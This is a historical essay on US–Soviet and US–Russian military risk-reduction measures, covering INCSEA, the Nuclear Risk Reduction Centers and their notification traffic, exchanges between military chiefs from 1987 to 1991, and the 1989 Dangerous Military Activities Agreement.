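On 12 February 1988 the Soviet frigate *Bezzavetnyy* ran along the port side of the American cruiser *Yorktown* in the Black Sea and struck it. A second Soviet warship hit the destroyer *Caron*. The Americans were exercising innocent passage, the right of foreign ships to cross a state's territorial waters as long as they do nothing threatening. The Soviet government did not accept that they had this right off its Black Sea coast. *Yorktown* and *Caron* had sailed the same waters two years earlier, and the Soviet foreign ministry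 had protested (Hampton Roads Naval Museum, 2018).

INCSEA covers only waters beyond the territorial sea, and these ships were inside it, so the collisions do not show that the agreement failed. The Soviet captains hit the American ships on purpose to force them out, not because they misread a signal or misjudged a turn. The Americans had gone there on purpose to assert a legal right, and better signals could not have settled the disagreement over that right.

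Diplomats had to settle the legal dispute behind the collisions. They did so in September 1989 at Jackson Hole, Wyoming, where the two governments issued a joint statement with a uniform interpretation of the rules on innocent passage. It confirmed that warships have this right and do not need to give notice or ask permission first. The statement did not resolve the older argument over fixed distances.

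### Whether the agreement still works

Russia took over the Soviet Union's obligations, and the reviews continued after 1991, with some breaks of several years. In April 2016 two Russian attack aircraft made repeated low passes over the American destroyer *Donald Cook* in the Baltic. Two months later the navies met for a review in Naples, where the Americans objected to such flights, according to Stars and Stripes (2016). They met again at Newport, Rhode Island, in July 2017. That November a Russian fighter came within 50 feet of an American patrol aircraft over the Black Sea. Russia may have meant the flights as a message, in which case an American complaint that they were dangerous would only have confirmed to Russia that the Americans had understood it.

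INCSEA renews automatically every three years unless one side gives six months' notice that it is leaving. Russia Matters' *U.S.-Russian and Multilateral Agreements to Prevent War* listed it as in force in January 2020, and a U.S. Naval Institute article described it as still in place in December 2023, almost two years after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, so it is probably still in force in 2026. It is much less certain that the navies still use it, because the agreement can renew without a review and there is no clear public evidence that they met under it in 2025 or 2026.

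## The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers of 1987

By the early 1980s the US and Soviet navies had a routine for handling incidents between them, but the two countries' nuclear forces had nothing similar, because the Accidents Measures Agreement of 1971 had not created an office to send or receive the warnings it required.

Senators Gary Hart, Henry Jackson and Sam Nunn made early proposals for a nuclear risk reduction centre, according to *Next Steps in the Creation of an Accidental Nuclear War Prevention Center*, a paper from CISAC, a research centre at Stanford University. William Perry, a former Pentagon official who supported the idea, had personally experienced a false warning of a large Soviet missile strike, caused by a computer malfunction at NORAD, the command that watches for attacks on North America.

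### From a crisis centre to a message link

In 1983 a working group that Nunn had started with Senator John Warner proposed two centres that would keep a 24-hour watch for events that could lead to a nuclear incident. Their staffs would tell each other about military actions that might be misread, stay in close contact during an incident of nuclear terrorism, and hold a dialogue on "nuclear doctrines, forces, and activities". All of this would be voluntary. The plan combined crisis prevention with crisis management. In 1984 Nunn and Warner sponsored a Senate resolution urging President Reagan to negotiate it with Moscow.

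Two members of the group, Barry Blechman and Michael Krepon, soon set out a more cautious version in *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (1986). They recommended that each country staff its own centre and begin with "clearinghouse" work, exchanging the notifications that existing agreements required. Diplomats and the hotline would still handle disputes. The two hoped the centres would later take on more, such as hosting the annual INCSEA review and planning jointly for nuclear terrorism. They also thought a permanent institution could protect this work when relations between the governments were bad.

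Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, agreed at their Geneva summit in November 1985 to let experts study the idea. The experts met twice in 1986, and formal negotiations took two short rounds, in January and May 1987. Richard Perle of the Pentagon and Robert Linhard of the White House led the American side, and Ambassador Aleksei Obukhov led the Soviet one, according to a Reagan Library (1987) statement announcing the agreement on 5 May. The two foreign ministers, George Shultz and Eduard Shevardnadze, signed it in Washington on 15 September. In remarks published by the American Presidency Project (1987), Reagan said it would create the first new direct channel between the two capitals since the hotline.

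The agreed centres would pass notifications but would not host dialogue on doctrine or help manage crises. Gottemoeller and Zhukov report that some American commentators blamed the White House, suspecting that it had cut the proposal down to keep Congress from influencing its negotiations with Moscow. The commentators they cite include Blechman, who had lost part of his own plan. The Los Angeles Times' *The Washington Summit* (1987) describes more ordinary resistance within the government. The State Department was unenthusiastic at first, and the Pentagon opposed the idea because it thought the Soviets would use the centres for spying.

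Gottemoeller and Zhukov also give a second explanation, based on two CIA reports, that the American delegation proposed several roles for the centres, including notifications of military exercises, but the Soviet delegation insisted on keeping them strictly nuclear. One of the reports, *US-Soviet Bilateral Exchanges Since the Geneva Summit* (1986), supports a weaker claim. At the first meeting, in May 1986, the Soviets mostly listened to the American ideas "in order to study them carefully". They tried to link the subject to arms control and persuaded the Americans to add "nuclear" before "risk reduction centers". The other report dates from June 1987, after the negotiations had ended.

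The two explanations are compatible, because each government feared what the other might learn. According to American officials, the Kremlin worried that a centre in Moscow would be used to obtain state secrets, much as the Pentagon worried about a centre in Washington. Negotiators also considered having Soviet and American officers work side by side in both centres, but the same fear led them to drop the idea, because the rooms would contain sensitive military communications equipment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Reagan, Soviet Aide OK Modest Nuclear Accord*. The suspicion about Congress may be correct, but there is little evidence for it, and the narrowing can be explained without it. Even supporters such as Blechman and Krepon had expected most of the centres' early work to be technical.

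### The agreement and its two protocols

The main text has seven short articles. Friedersdorf (1988) sent it and the two protocols to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva with *Letter Dated 8 March 1988 Addressed to the President of the Conference*. Each country had to set up a centre in its own capital, under its own government's control, and staff it as it saw fit. Representatives of the two centres had to meet at least once a year to discuss how the system was working. The agreement has no end date, and a government must give 12 months' written notice to leave, twice as much as INCSEA requires.

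The first protocol lists what the centres must send. In 1987 the list had two items, both about ballistic missile launches: those that the 1971 agreement already required each side to announce, and those that came under the INCSEA rule on dangerous activities at sea. The protocol does not mention large bomber exercises or other manoeuvres, although the Los Angeles Times reported on the day of the signing that the centres would announce these too. The governments could add to the list by agreement, and they later added major strategic exercises.

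Under the same protocol, either side may send other messages "as a display of good will". All traffic is confidential unless both governments agree otherwise. This makes awkward messages easier to send, but it also makes it hard for outsiders to judge what the centres have achieved.

Under the second protocol, the centres exchanged faxes over two satellite circuits, one on the international Intelsat system and one on the Soviet Statsionar system. Both sides used the same make and model of fax machine, and each wrote in its own language. A security device scrambled every page by combining it with random data from a floppy disk, and each embassy delivered the keying material the other side needed. Operators could also type to each other about upcoming messages on a text line called an "orderwire". The Soviets bought their equipment from the Americans.

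The centres did not yet exist when Gorbachev came to Washington that December to sign the INF Treaty, which relied on them to carry its notifications. General Nikolai Chervov, an arms control expert at the Soviet defence ministry, told Warner that the centres would be "monitoring the heartbeat of this treaty". American agencies had argued for months over which of them would house the US centre, and settled on the State Department only in late November. The Pentagon did not want it because liaison officers from the Soviet embassy would have a right of access.

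Reagan formally established the American centre in March 1988 and put an assistant secretary of state, H. Allen Holmes, in charge. According to the Reagan Library (1988), the State Department appointed the staff director, who ran the centre day to day, and the Defense Department appointed the deputy. The Soviet government put its centre in the Ministry of Defence, so American messages went from the State Department directly to the ministry that ran the Soviet armed forces. Both centres opened on 1 April 1988, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Agreement Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*.

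### How a notification travels

The Ballistic Missile Launch Notification Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in Moscow on 31 May 1988, requires at least 24 hours' notice of the planned date, launch area and impact area for every launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile. Under the 1971 agreement, a missile fired from one end of the Soviet Union to the other had needed no notice.

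Soviet officers would write the details in Russian, in the agreed format. An operator in Moscow would tell Washington over the orderwire that a message was coming and then send the page. The duty staff in Washington would translate it at once and pass it to the agencies concerned, presumably including those responsible for missile warning. When American sensors picked up the launch, their crews could compare its time and place with the notice. For an American test, the roles would be reversed, and staff in Moscow would do the translation.

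Gottemoeller and Zhukov describe the notifications as "in essence preauthorized". The governments have already agreed that a launch requires a notice and what the notice must contain, so the duty officer can send one without a senior official's permission. Without this agreement, a senior official would have to decide before each test whether it was wise to tell a rival about it, and the rival would have to work out why it was being told. A fixed format also makes translation faster and mistakes less likely. Because a notice is due before every launch, a launch without one stands out.

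Staff at the two centres exchange test messages every two hours, even when they have nothing to report, so they should discover a fault within hours rather than during an emergency. In 1995 the governments replaced the fax machines with a system for sending scanned files. Hammer (2023) reports in *Inside the Little-Known U.S. Arms Control Center in Daily Contact With Russia* that by 2023 the American centre had two backup sites and was connected to Russia by both satellites and undersea cables.

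### From missile launches to cyberattacks

In 1988 the two centres exchanged about 1,800 messages under two agreements. By 1997 the American centre was handling about 15,000 notifications a year under about 20 agreements, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The 1997 figure covers every country the centre dealt with, more than 100 of them directly or indirectly, so the increase does not measure growth in traffic between Washington and Moscow alone.

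The growth came from new treaties. A clause letting the governments extend the list of notifications made it easy to add those for the START treaties on strategic weapons and for limits on underground nuclear tests. The American centre then took on agreements outside the nuclear field, including the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, the Vienna Document on military activities and the Chemical Weapons Convention. When the Soviet Union broke up, the centre opened links with Belarus, Ukraine and Kazakhstan, which had inherited Soviet nuclear weapons. In *Nuclear Risk Reduction Agreement Anniversary*, the State Department spokesman Foley (1997) said the centre was originally meant to carry occasional clarifying messages.

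Russia also expanded its centre's role, using it to exchange notifications under the Vienna Document and two 1990s agreements that limit forces and exercises near the Chinese border.

Gottemoeller and Zhukov obtained the American centre's figures for 2017 to 2022 from its director, Jody Daniel. The table adds together the notifications the centre sent and received. New START, the 2010 treaty on strategic nuclear weapons, involved only the United States and Russia, but most of the other rows include many countries.

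| Agreement | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| New START (strategic nuclear weapons) | 2,207 | 2,420 | 2,368 | 2,120 | 1,704 | 2,073 |
| Vienna Document (military activities in Europe) | 1,643 | 1,784 | 1,918 | 1,124 | 1,276 | 1,597 |
| Conventional Armed Forces in Europe | 1,191 | 1,158 | 1,024 | 957 | 925 | 899 |
| Open Skies (observation flights) | 1,001 | 647 | 1,004 | 578 | – | – |
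| Chemical Weapons Convention | 132 | 131 | 171 | 118 | 113 | 199 |
| Hague Code of Conduct (missile and space launches) | 46 | 48 | 44 | 131 | 132 | 180 |
| Two treaties on underground nuclear explosions | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| INF Treaty | 12 | 6 | 2 | – | – | – |
| Service and miscellaneous messages | 10 | 27 | 13 | 12 | 2 | 12 |

New START accounted for about two in five of the notifications in 2022. The figures do not list the 1988 launch agreement separately, probably because the centre counted those launches under New START. Open Skies is not listed after 2020, the year the United States left that treaty, and the INF Treaty ended in 2019. The centre's traffic therefore depended on which treaties were in force and could fall quickly when they ended.

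In 2013 the United States and Russia began exchanging cyber notifications under a set of confidence-building measures. The American centre also sends these notifications to members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), a group of 57 states that includes Russia. It first did so after the SolarWinds attack of 2020, in which intruders hid malicious code in updates to widely used network software. In 2021 the American government renamed the centre the National and Nuclear Risk Reduction Center to reflect its wider work.

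The centre counted only 26 cyber notifications between 2017 and 2022, fewer than it handled for New START in an average week. One reason may be that a cyber notice is harder to use. A warning crew can check a launch notice against its own sensors, but a government notified of an intrusion may have no independent way to tell who was responsible. The sender also has to judge whether an intrusion is serious enough to report, a decision that a standard launch notice doesn't require.

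### The Norwegian rocket and the message of 11 September

In January 1995 the Russian warning system detected a Black Brant XII research rocket rising from Norway. The scientists who launched it had notified the Russian foreign ministry in advance through a procedure they had used before, but the notice never reached the Ministry of Defence, and the officers on duty did not know what the rocket was. President Boris Yeltsin put Russia's strategic forces on high alert. For several minutes he and his commanders considered whether to activate the "nuclear briefcases" that would let them order a strike.

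Gottemoeller and Zhukov think it is fair to assume that the notice would have reached the right people if Norway had been able to send it through the Russian risk reduction centre. This is plausible because the centre was inside the Ministry of Defence, but it is not certain. Nobody has publicly explained why the foreign ministry's copy went missing, and a message can also get lost between offices of the same ministry. Norway was not a party to the 1987 agreement, so the episode shows a gap in who was connected to the centres and is little evidence of how well they worked.

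On 11 September 2001 the United States was raising its forces to DEFCON 3, a heightened state of alert, and officials worried that Russia would misread the move. The usual military link to Moscow ran through the Pentagon, and the attack on the building had cut it. Richard Armitage, the deputy secretary of state, sent a message through the risk reduction centre instead. The message, a framed copy of which hangs in the American centre, announced the alert and added, "This is not directed at Russia".

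No treaty required this message, but the 1987 protocol allowed voluntary communications of this kind. Armitage could send it quickly because staff on both sides already used the line every day for other things. President Vladimir Putin was the first foreign leader to telephone President Bush that day to offer help, although nothing shows that the message prompted his call.

In 1995 the senders had the right information and a procedure for delivering it, but the notice stopped at the wrong ministry. In 2001 the message went to an office whose job was to pass it on to the military. The comparison suggests that notices should go to an office with that responsibility, but it does not show that the 2001 message prevented a Russian alert. Relations with Moscow were fairly good, and Russian officers might well have guessed from the worldwide television coverage of the attacks why American forces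 were on alert.

### Whether the centres reduce the risk of war

Gottemoeller and Zhukov argue that the centres "have been effective in minimizing the risk of miscalculations or misunderstandings". They also write that there is little public evidence on whether the centres are the reason no accidental escalation has occurred. They say that the number of notifications does not show that the centres work, and that nuclear war has been too rare for anyone to measure small changes in its likelihood.

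The two positions are hard to reconcile if "effective" means the world became safer. The centres opened as the Cold War was ending, when the danger of war was falling for much larger reasons. To show that they made a difference, a historian would need a case in which officers saw something alarming, checked the notice and calmed down. Such cases may exist in classified files, but the two episodes that Gottemoeller and Zhukov discuss are a launch that was not reported through the centres and a message whose effect nobody has documented.

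Gottemoeller and Zhukov's evidence much better supports a narrower claim, that the centres deliver messages quickly and reliably. They say a government needs someone to answer, pass the message to the right agencies, and do it fast. The centres have met these conditions for decades, including during the collapse of the Soviet Union. Gottemoeller and Zhukov suggest measuring how long a routine message takes to reach other agencies in translation, and concede that any reduction in risk "depends on who reads the messages and how they react".

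The paper draws on experience and sources that favour the centres. Gottemoeller was the chief American negotiator of New START and later the under secretary of state responsible for arms control, and the account of daily practice comes largely from interviews with the American centre's director. The paper is therefore a good source on how the system runs but a less independent one on how much it matters. Even without proof that the centres have prevented a war, there is a reasonable argument for funding them, because they cost little compared with the weapons they report on and a false alarm could be catastrophic.

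However well the centres perform, they can help only a government that wants to avoid being misunderstood, not one that is trying to frighten its rival. When Putin announced a special alert for Russia's nuclear forces at the start of the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, he wanted other governments to notice. Washington responded by postponing a missile test and leaving its own alert level unchanged, and neither decision depended on the centres.

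### What still flows between Washington and Moscow

The routine exchanges continued at first despite the war. In 2022 the United States sent 1,182 notifications under New START and received 891 from Russia, about as many as in earlier years. The notifications covered events such as the movement of missiles and bombers, which helped each side interpret what it saw the other's forces doing.

In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation in New START and said it would return only if the United States stopped supporting Ukraine's defence. Russia stopped sending its regular notifications. The United States kept sending its own until June, hoping to persuade Russia to resume, and then stopped as well. Both governments said they would continue to announce ballistic missile launches under the 1988 agreement.

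By December 2023, according to Hammer, Russia's only remaining reports on its nuclear forces were these occasional launch notices. American officials expected the number of notifications Russia sent that year after the suspension to be less than a tenth of the 2019 total. The operators still tested the line every two hours, and a State Department official thought Moscow shared the American view that it was worth keeping. Gottemoeller told Hammer that the United States did not depend on notifications alone to follow Russia's nuclear forces, but that it had "lost something". A satellite might show that a missile had moved but not why, and the treaty reports had helped to explain such movements.

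New START expired on 5 February 2026. Liang (2026) reported in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* that the United States had not replied to a Russian offer to keep observing the treaty's main limits informally. Igor Korotchenko, a Russian military analyst, told the state news agency TASS that the two countries should at least keep announcing missile launches after the treaty ended. He described these notices as part of New START, but the 1988 agreement requires them separately, and the 1987 agreement that set up the centres has no expiry date. The two countries therefore no longer have to report the size and movement of their strategic forces under New START, but they must still give notice of launches.

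The two governments agreed in the same week to re-establish dialogue between their militaries, according to Africanews' *US, Russia Seek New Arms Talks as Last Nuclear Pact Expires* (2026). No clear public record shows what the centres have exchanged since then. They probably still exchange launch notices, line tests and maintenance messages, because these continued after the 2023 suspension and do not depend on New START.

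## Exchanges between military chiefs and defence ministers, 1987–1991

The staff of the risk reduction centres could announce a missile launch but could not discuss why either army was built the way it was. The two countries' most senior military officers began talking directly less than three months after their governments signed the agreement to set up the centres.

Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the Soviet General Staff, was in Washington in December 1987 for the signing of the INF Treaty. Frank Carlucci, the new Secretary of Defense, had met him in Moscow in October and invited him to the Pentagon. The Los Angeles Times' *Top Soviet Aide to See Pentagon Crisis Center* reports that officials had scheduled a meeting in Carlucci's office on 9 December and breakfast alone with Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the next morning. Crowe would then show Akhromeyev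 the National Military Command Center, whose wall displays could show the position of every American missile submarine. A spokesman promised that the displays would be blank while the Soviet party was in the room.

### The ministers meet in Bern

Carlucci and General Dmitri Yazov, the Soviet defence minister, had dinner in Bern on 15 March 1988 and talked for the next two days. Their predecessors had met at the 1979 summit, but Bern was the first full meeting with its own agenda, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘Historic’ Encounter to Open New Era in Ties*. Some newspapers wrongly called it the first meeting of the two countries' defence chiefs since the Second World War.

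Carlucci most wanted to ask about doctrine. The Warsaw Pact had announced a defensive doctrine, and Soviet officials spoke of "sufficiency", meaning they would keep only the forces they needed for defence. Soviet civilians called it "reasonable sufficiency" and the military called it "defence sufficiency". Carlucci hoped to learn whether forces in Europe would change under either one.

Carlucci did not get a clear answer, and concluded that there were "no visible signs of change in doctrine" (Tarrant, 1988, *Carlucci still unclear on Soviet line*). He asked several times about the Soviet lead in tanks and artillery, and Yazov replied that the Americans had more helicopters and combat aircraft in Europe. Yazov also objected to a new generation of American chemical weapons. He expressed regret for the killing of Major Nicholson and agreed to look into it, but did not give the official apology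 Carlucci asked for.

The two ministers agreed to arrange visits between their war colleges, to experiment with ways of identifying nuclear weapons aboard ships, and to do more to prevent dangerous incidents. Then news arrived that Soviet-supplied Nicaraguan troops had crossed into Honduras, and Carlucci spent part of the last session protesting. He told reporters that the talks had been "good but not sensational", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Hear U.S. Protest on Nicaragua*.

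### Akhromeyev's American tour

Akhromeyev returned to the United States as Crowe's guest from 6 to 11 July 1988. He went to sea on a new aircraft carrier, visited a nuclear missile silo, watched an army field exercise and toured a bomber base, where he sat in the cockpit of a B-1. Edward Rowny, a retired general who advised Reagan on arms control, recalled that the marshal was astonished to see aircraft take off and land on the carrier at night. American sergeants also impressed him, because the Soviet army had no comparable group of experienced career soldiers between its officers and conscripts.

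A satellite photograph could not have shown him these things. They were also useful military intelligence, much like what the liaison missions collected in East Germany, except that here the host chose what the visitor saw.

The most revealing conversations took place away from the bases. In *Akhromeyev Visit*, a memorandum written later that month, Rowny describes a speech Akhromeyev gave at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American foreign policy institute, and the questions that followed. Rowny dates the speech to Monday 12 July, but that Monday was the 11th.

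When asked what Soviet forces were doing differently in their exercises, Akhromeyev said they now aimed to use counteroffensives to give politicians 20 days to reach a settlement. He compared this to boxing, in which a fighter has to land blows as well as block them. When another questioner asked whether the counterattacks would be limited to conventional forces, Akhromeyev said the Soviets would use whatever force was necessary, an answer that Rowny noted as "ominous".

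Rowny then pressed General Chervov of the Soviet defence ministry to explain the 20 days. Chervov said the problem was "to play to a tie". He explained that the Soviet army had to counterattack without giving NATO an excuse to use nuclear weapons, because the Soviets would automatically respond with their own. Rowny asked whether he really believed that NATO could or would attack. Chervov conceded that it could not attack on the ground, but said it could from the air and the sea, and that Soviet officers learned to assume hostile intentions. He ended by saying the Soviets would have to work harder on their defensive doctrine, about which they had "only vague ideas" so far.

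This helps explain why Carlucci had learned so little in Bern. The Soviet generals called a war defensive if the other side started it, and still planned to fight it with large counterattacks. An army needs many of the same tanks and guns for a counteroffensive as for an invasion, so American analysts might have seen no change in Soviet forces even if Akhromeyev was sincere. Chervov's admission also suggests a simpler reason, that the General Staff had not yet worked out what the new doctrine required. Rowny was sceptical and thought the speech full of generalities, and his memorandum is only one side's record. It reached people who could use it, including Colin Powell, then Reagan's national security adviser.

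Marshal Akhromeyev complained several times that American carriers and naval air bases surrounded the Soviet Union. In the Naval Submarine League's *Extract from Remarks*, an American speaker recalls that Akhromeyev looked him in the eye that summer and said, "You, you're the problem." When Rowny asked whether he really expected NATO to attack first, Akhromeyev said that he had been taught so since childhood and that he could never forget the siege of Leningrad.

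On the last day of the tour, Akhromeyev promised reporters at the Pentagon that Soviet strategy for a conventional war in Europe would become "purely defensive". According to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988), he told Crowe to watch closely for the changes, and Crowe said he would.

### A working group and a calendar

The two chiefs also released a joint statement on 11 July, reprinted in *Selected Works of Admiral William J. Crowe, Jr., USN* (Crowe, 2013). The statement set up a working group of American and Soviet officers whose main tasks were to examine how quickly each side's forces could contact the other's to prevent or stop dangerous activity, and to look for kinds of dangerous activity that no existing agreement covered. The chiefs said they did not intend to replace INCSEA or the 1947 agreement on the liaison missions.

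Major General George Lee Butler and General Anatoly Bolyatko ran the group, which produced the Dangerous Military Activities Agreement after nine months of work. CISAC's *Reducing the Risk of Dangerous Military Activities* describes this as the first time that military officers headed such negotiations. However, naval staffs had done much of the work on INCSEA, so it was more novel that the heads of both armed forces supervised the talks and gave the group its instructions.

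Crowe and Akhromeyev also exchanged letters that put into effect a plan of military contacts for 1988 to 1990. The plan provided for reciprocal visits by military leaders, historians, warships, medical workers and sports teams, with a review due in 1990. Crowe said in June 1989 that the plan was on schedule and that he hoped the review would add to it.

Once a port visit was in the calendar, junior officers on a naval staff could arrange dates and berths without first having to find out whether the two governments were on good enough terms. The exchanges soon extended to commanders below the chiefs. Richard Kem, who served at the headquarters of US Army Europe, recalled that his commander was next in line for an exchange after the leaders, defence ministers and military chiefs had met.

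### What the Soviets opened in return

Carlucci spent four days in the Soviet Union in August 1988, on a trip that matched Akhromeyev's. The Pentagon complained that the Soviets withheld details of his schedule until the last minute, according to the Los Angeles Times' *He’ll Match Kremlin Marshal’s U.S. Bases Visit*. On 2 August he visited Kubinka air base, outside Moscow, and boarded the new strategic bomber that NATO called the Blackjack. He also saw the MiG-29 fighter and watched war games at an army artillery division. His military aide, General Fornell, examined the Blackjack's bomb bay and thought the launcher inside very similar to the B-1B's, according to a trade-press report reproduced by The Black Vault. The Soviets did not let him linger near the electronics.

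Carlucci told a news conference in Moscow that the visits had not persuaded him. "We, for example, have seen no change in force structure", he said, according to the Northern Star's *Carlucci inspects lates Soviet Blackjack bomber* (1988). He had seen no change in Soviet military spending either. He had sat in a Soviet bomber's cockpit and seen how it was built, but to learn how the Soviets planned to use it, he needed evidence about the size, position and training of their forces. Some of that evidence came in December, when Gorbachev announced at the United Nations that he would cut Soviet forces unilaterally.

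Crowe went to the Soviet Union on 12 June 1989 and visited nine cities in ten days. General Mikhail Moiseyev had by then replaced Akhromeyev as chief of the General Staff. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that Crowe sailed on a guided missile cruiser, boarded a nuclear submarine at Murmansk, visited a missile silo, sat in the Blackjack's cockpit and watched the army practise new tactics. Moiseyev said the Soviets had wanted to show that they were complying with their defensive doctrine.

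Crowe addressed that claim on 13 June in a speech to officers at the Voroshilov General Staff Academy. He welcomed Gorbachev's cuts but said they would affect "only the margins of Soviet military power". The Soviet Union would still have the world's largest active armed forces and more equipment than all of NATO in many categories, he said, and Americans found it hard to see why defence required so much. Crowe also cited the size of Soviet forces to answer the complaint about the US Navy. He said NATO would have to bring reinforcements across the sea to face a larger Soviet army, so the United States needed a navy that could keep the sea lanes open. He told the officers that they would reach the same conclusion in his position.

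Akhromeyev, by then an adviser to Gorbachev, did not accept this. The following month he called talks on naval forces "a major prerequisite for further improvement" in relations (Los Angeles Times, 1989). He feared that the United States would agree to cut ground forces in Europe and then build up its carrier groups without limit. The visits had made each side's reasons clearer to the other but had not settled the dispute over naval power.

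### Yazov in the United States, and the last visits

The exchanges made more progress on how each side took decisions. In July 1988 Akhromeyev mostly avoided an audience member's question about how Soviet civilian leaders fitted into military decisions. A year later Crowe told the Voroshilov academy that Americans still had a limited understanding of the subject. Yazov explained part of it to Carlucci's successor, Dick Cheney, during a visit to the United States on 2 October 1989. According to the American record, held by the National Security Archive (1989), he described the Defence Council, a body under the Soviet head of state whose members included the premier, the foreign minister and the defence minister, and compared it to the American National Security Council. This basic information would matter to anyone in Washington trying to work out who in Moscow could order an alert.

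Crowe had retired two days earlier, and Powell replaced him. Crowe returned to the Soviet Union from 17 to 25 March 1990 and testified to a committee of the Supreme Soviet, the Soviet parliament. *Trip Report*, by a member of his party, describes the journey as an extension of the exchanges Crowe had started. Official visits also continued. Moiseyev toured the United States in the autumn of 1990, Cheney went to Moscow that October, and Powell visited the Soviet Union in July 1991.

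### Personal trust or political orders?

Time reported in 1988 that Crowe arranged Akhromeyev's tour because the two men had got on well at the Pentagon the previous December. Akhromeyev said they spent "dozens of hours" together on the tour, and that Crowe explained American history and attitudes in a way he had never found in books. Akhromeyev returned to Washington as Crowe's guest in July 1989, after giving up command of the General Staff, and President Bush met him for an hour. This suggests real trust, although most of the evidence is what the two men said in public while one was the other's guest.

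The evidence that the military acted on political orders is stronger. Officials had discussed a meeting of defence ministers on and off for almost a decade, but it took place only after Reagan and Gorbachev wanted better relations. Gorbachev had personally chosen Yazov in 1987, after a young West German landed a light aircraft in Red Square and gave him a reason to purge the defence ministry. Akhromeyev told reporters in July 1988 that he and Crowe had not negotiated on outstanding military issues because their political leaders had not instructed them to. Crowe also repeatedly credited the leaders' courage.

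Gorbachev also decided what came of the talks. According to the National Security Archive, in 1988 he reported to the Politburo on the Carlucci–Yazov meeting in Bern and turned his attention to the imbalance of conventional forces in Europe. The same discussion covered his own conversations with two American senators, so the meeting was only one influence on him. But Gorbachev, rather than Yazov, eventually gave a substantial answer to Carlucci's questions about tanks.

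The military men acted on their own views as well as on orders from above. Time's *The Summit's Good Soldiers* blamed them for thwarting their leaders' wish for a more upbeat end to the 1988 Moscow summit. Officers who knew and respected each other could still join in resisting an agreement their leaders wanted.

After Moiseyev took over from Akhromeyev, the working group finished its agreement and Moiseyev signed it. This is the best evidence that the contacts did not depend on the friendship between Crowe and Akhromeyev. The most likely explanation is that Reagan and Gorbachev made the exchanges possible, while Crowe and Akhromeyev made them longer and franker than they needed to be and gave other officers a plan to follow.

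### The coup of August 1991

On 19 August 1991 a group of senior Soviet officials announced that they had taken power while Gorbachev was confined to his holiday home in Crimea. Yazov, one of the group, sent tanks into Moscow. Akhromeyev returned from holiday to offer the group his help. The coup collapsed on 21 August, and three days later Akhromeyev killed himself.

Yazov had dealt with two American defence secretaries over more than three years, and Akhromeyev had a closer relationship with an American officer than any other Soviet commander of his rank. Both men still supported the coup against Gorbachev, who had authorised the exchanges. Rowny later judged Akhromeyev a professional who wanted to reform the Soviet armed forces and also "a true believer in Communism". Akhromeyev had never hidden this belief from the Americans, and in 1988 he told his audience that Gorbachev would reform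 the economy along the lines Marx had laid down.

Crowe and Carlucci had set out to prevent accidental clashes and to learn how Soviet commanders thought, not to influence who ruled in Moscow, so it would be unfair to call the coup a failure of the exchanges. Its leaders were also trying to hold the Soviet Union together rather than start a conflict with the United States. The coup does show that an officer can be candid and friendly with his foreign counterparts and still act in ways they would not expect when he believes his own state is in danger. By the end of August Yazov was under arrest and Akhromeyev was dead, but the agreement that came out of their meetings with the Americans remained in force.

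## The Dangerous Military Activities Agreement of 1989

INCSEA applied only beyond the territorial sea and had no rules for soldiers on land. In 1987, while the two countries were discussing more contacts between their armed forces, Admiral Crowe proposed a high-level forum like the annual naval review. According to the U.S. Navy instruction of 2008, senior officers would meet regularly to discuss how to avoid dangerous confrontations on land and in territorial waters.

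The working group that Crowe and Marshal Akhromeyev set up in July 1988 turned this idea into a draft agreement. It met six times between October 1988 and May 1989 under Generals Butler and Bolyatko. The officers identified specific situations in which American and Soviet forces might injure each other's people or damage each other's equipment, then wrote rules for them modelled on INCSEA. Crowe and General Moiseyev signed the agreement at the Soviet defence ministry on 12 June 1989.

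Leaving this work to the two military staffs had practical advantages. Much of the agreement consists of radio frequencies, signals and steps for a crew that has crossed a border by mistake, and officers could judge whether these would work. The DMA Agreement also covers all the armed forces of both countries, including the US Coast Guard and the Soviet Border Troops, and the two navies could not have made promises for the other services. CISAC regarded the agreement as a step towards a much wider network of talks between the two militaries.

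### The four activities

The United Nations' *Agreement on the prevention of dangerous military activities* (1990) gives the full text. Under Article II, each government must take measures to prevent its forces from:

- entering the other's national territory by mistake or because of force majeure, meaning circumstances beyond their control, such as engine failure;
- using a laser in a way that could injure the other side's personnel or damage its equipment;
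- hampering the other side's forces in a Special Caution Area, a region where both governments have agreed to take extra care, in a way that could cause injury or damage;
- interfering with the other side's command and control networks, the systems through which commanders direct their forces, in a way that could cause injury or damage.

If one of these activities leads to an incident, both governments must take measures to end it quickly and "without resort to the threat or use of force".

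The agreement applies only in peacetime and only when the two countries' forces operate close to each other, although it does not define how close. It defines "equipment" as ships, aircraft and ground hardware, and its definition of aircraft excludes spacecraft. Damaging a satellite with a laser would therefore not count as a dangerous activity.

Article VIII preserves each side's right to self-defence, alone or with allies, and its rights of navigation and overflight. An officer who believes an intruder is attacking can still open fire, so the promise not to use force depends heavily on how he interprets what he sees. The two general staffs would probably not have accepted the promise without this exception.

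The rules apply to American forces even under NATO command, but they do not bind other NATO members' forces. If an incident takes place on an ally's territory, the government concerned may consult that ally about what to do.

### Crossing a border by mistake

Annex 2 sets out what to do when one side's forces enter the other's territory. Suppose an American patrol aircraft lost an engine off Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East, and could not avoid entering Soviet airspace. Its crew would have to keep trying to contact Soviet forces, if possible before crossing the border. The Soviet officers who answered would have to give instructions and whatever help they could.

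The crew would then either leave Soviet territory or go to a place the Soviets chose. If they went there, the Soviets would have to let them contact their defence attaché or consulate as soon as possible. The Soviets would also have to look after the crew, protect the aircraft and help with repairs so that the Americans could leave at the earliest opportunity.

A lost crew may not know it has anything to report. In that case, the forces whose territory it is approaching must contact the crew, and keep trying until they get through. They must warn the crew and ask for an explanation, and they should recommend a way to avoid crossing the border if there is still time.

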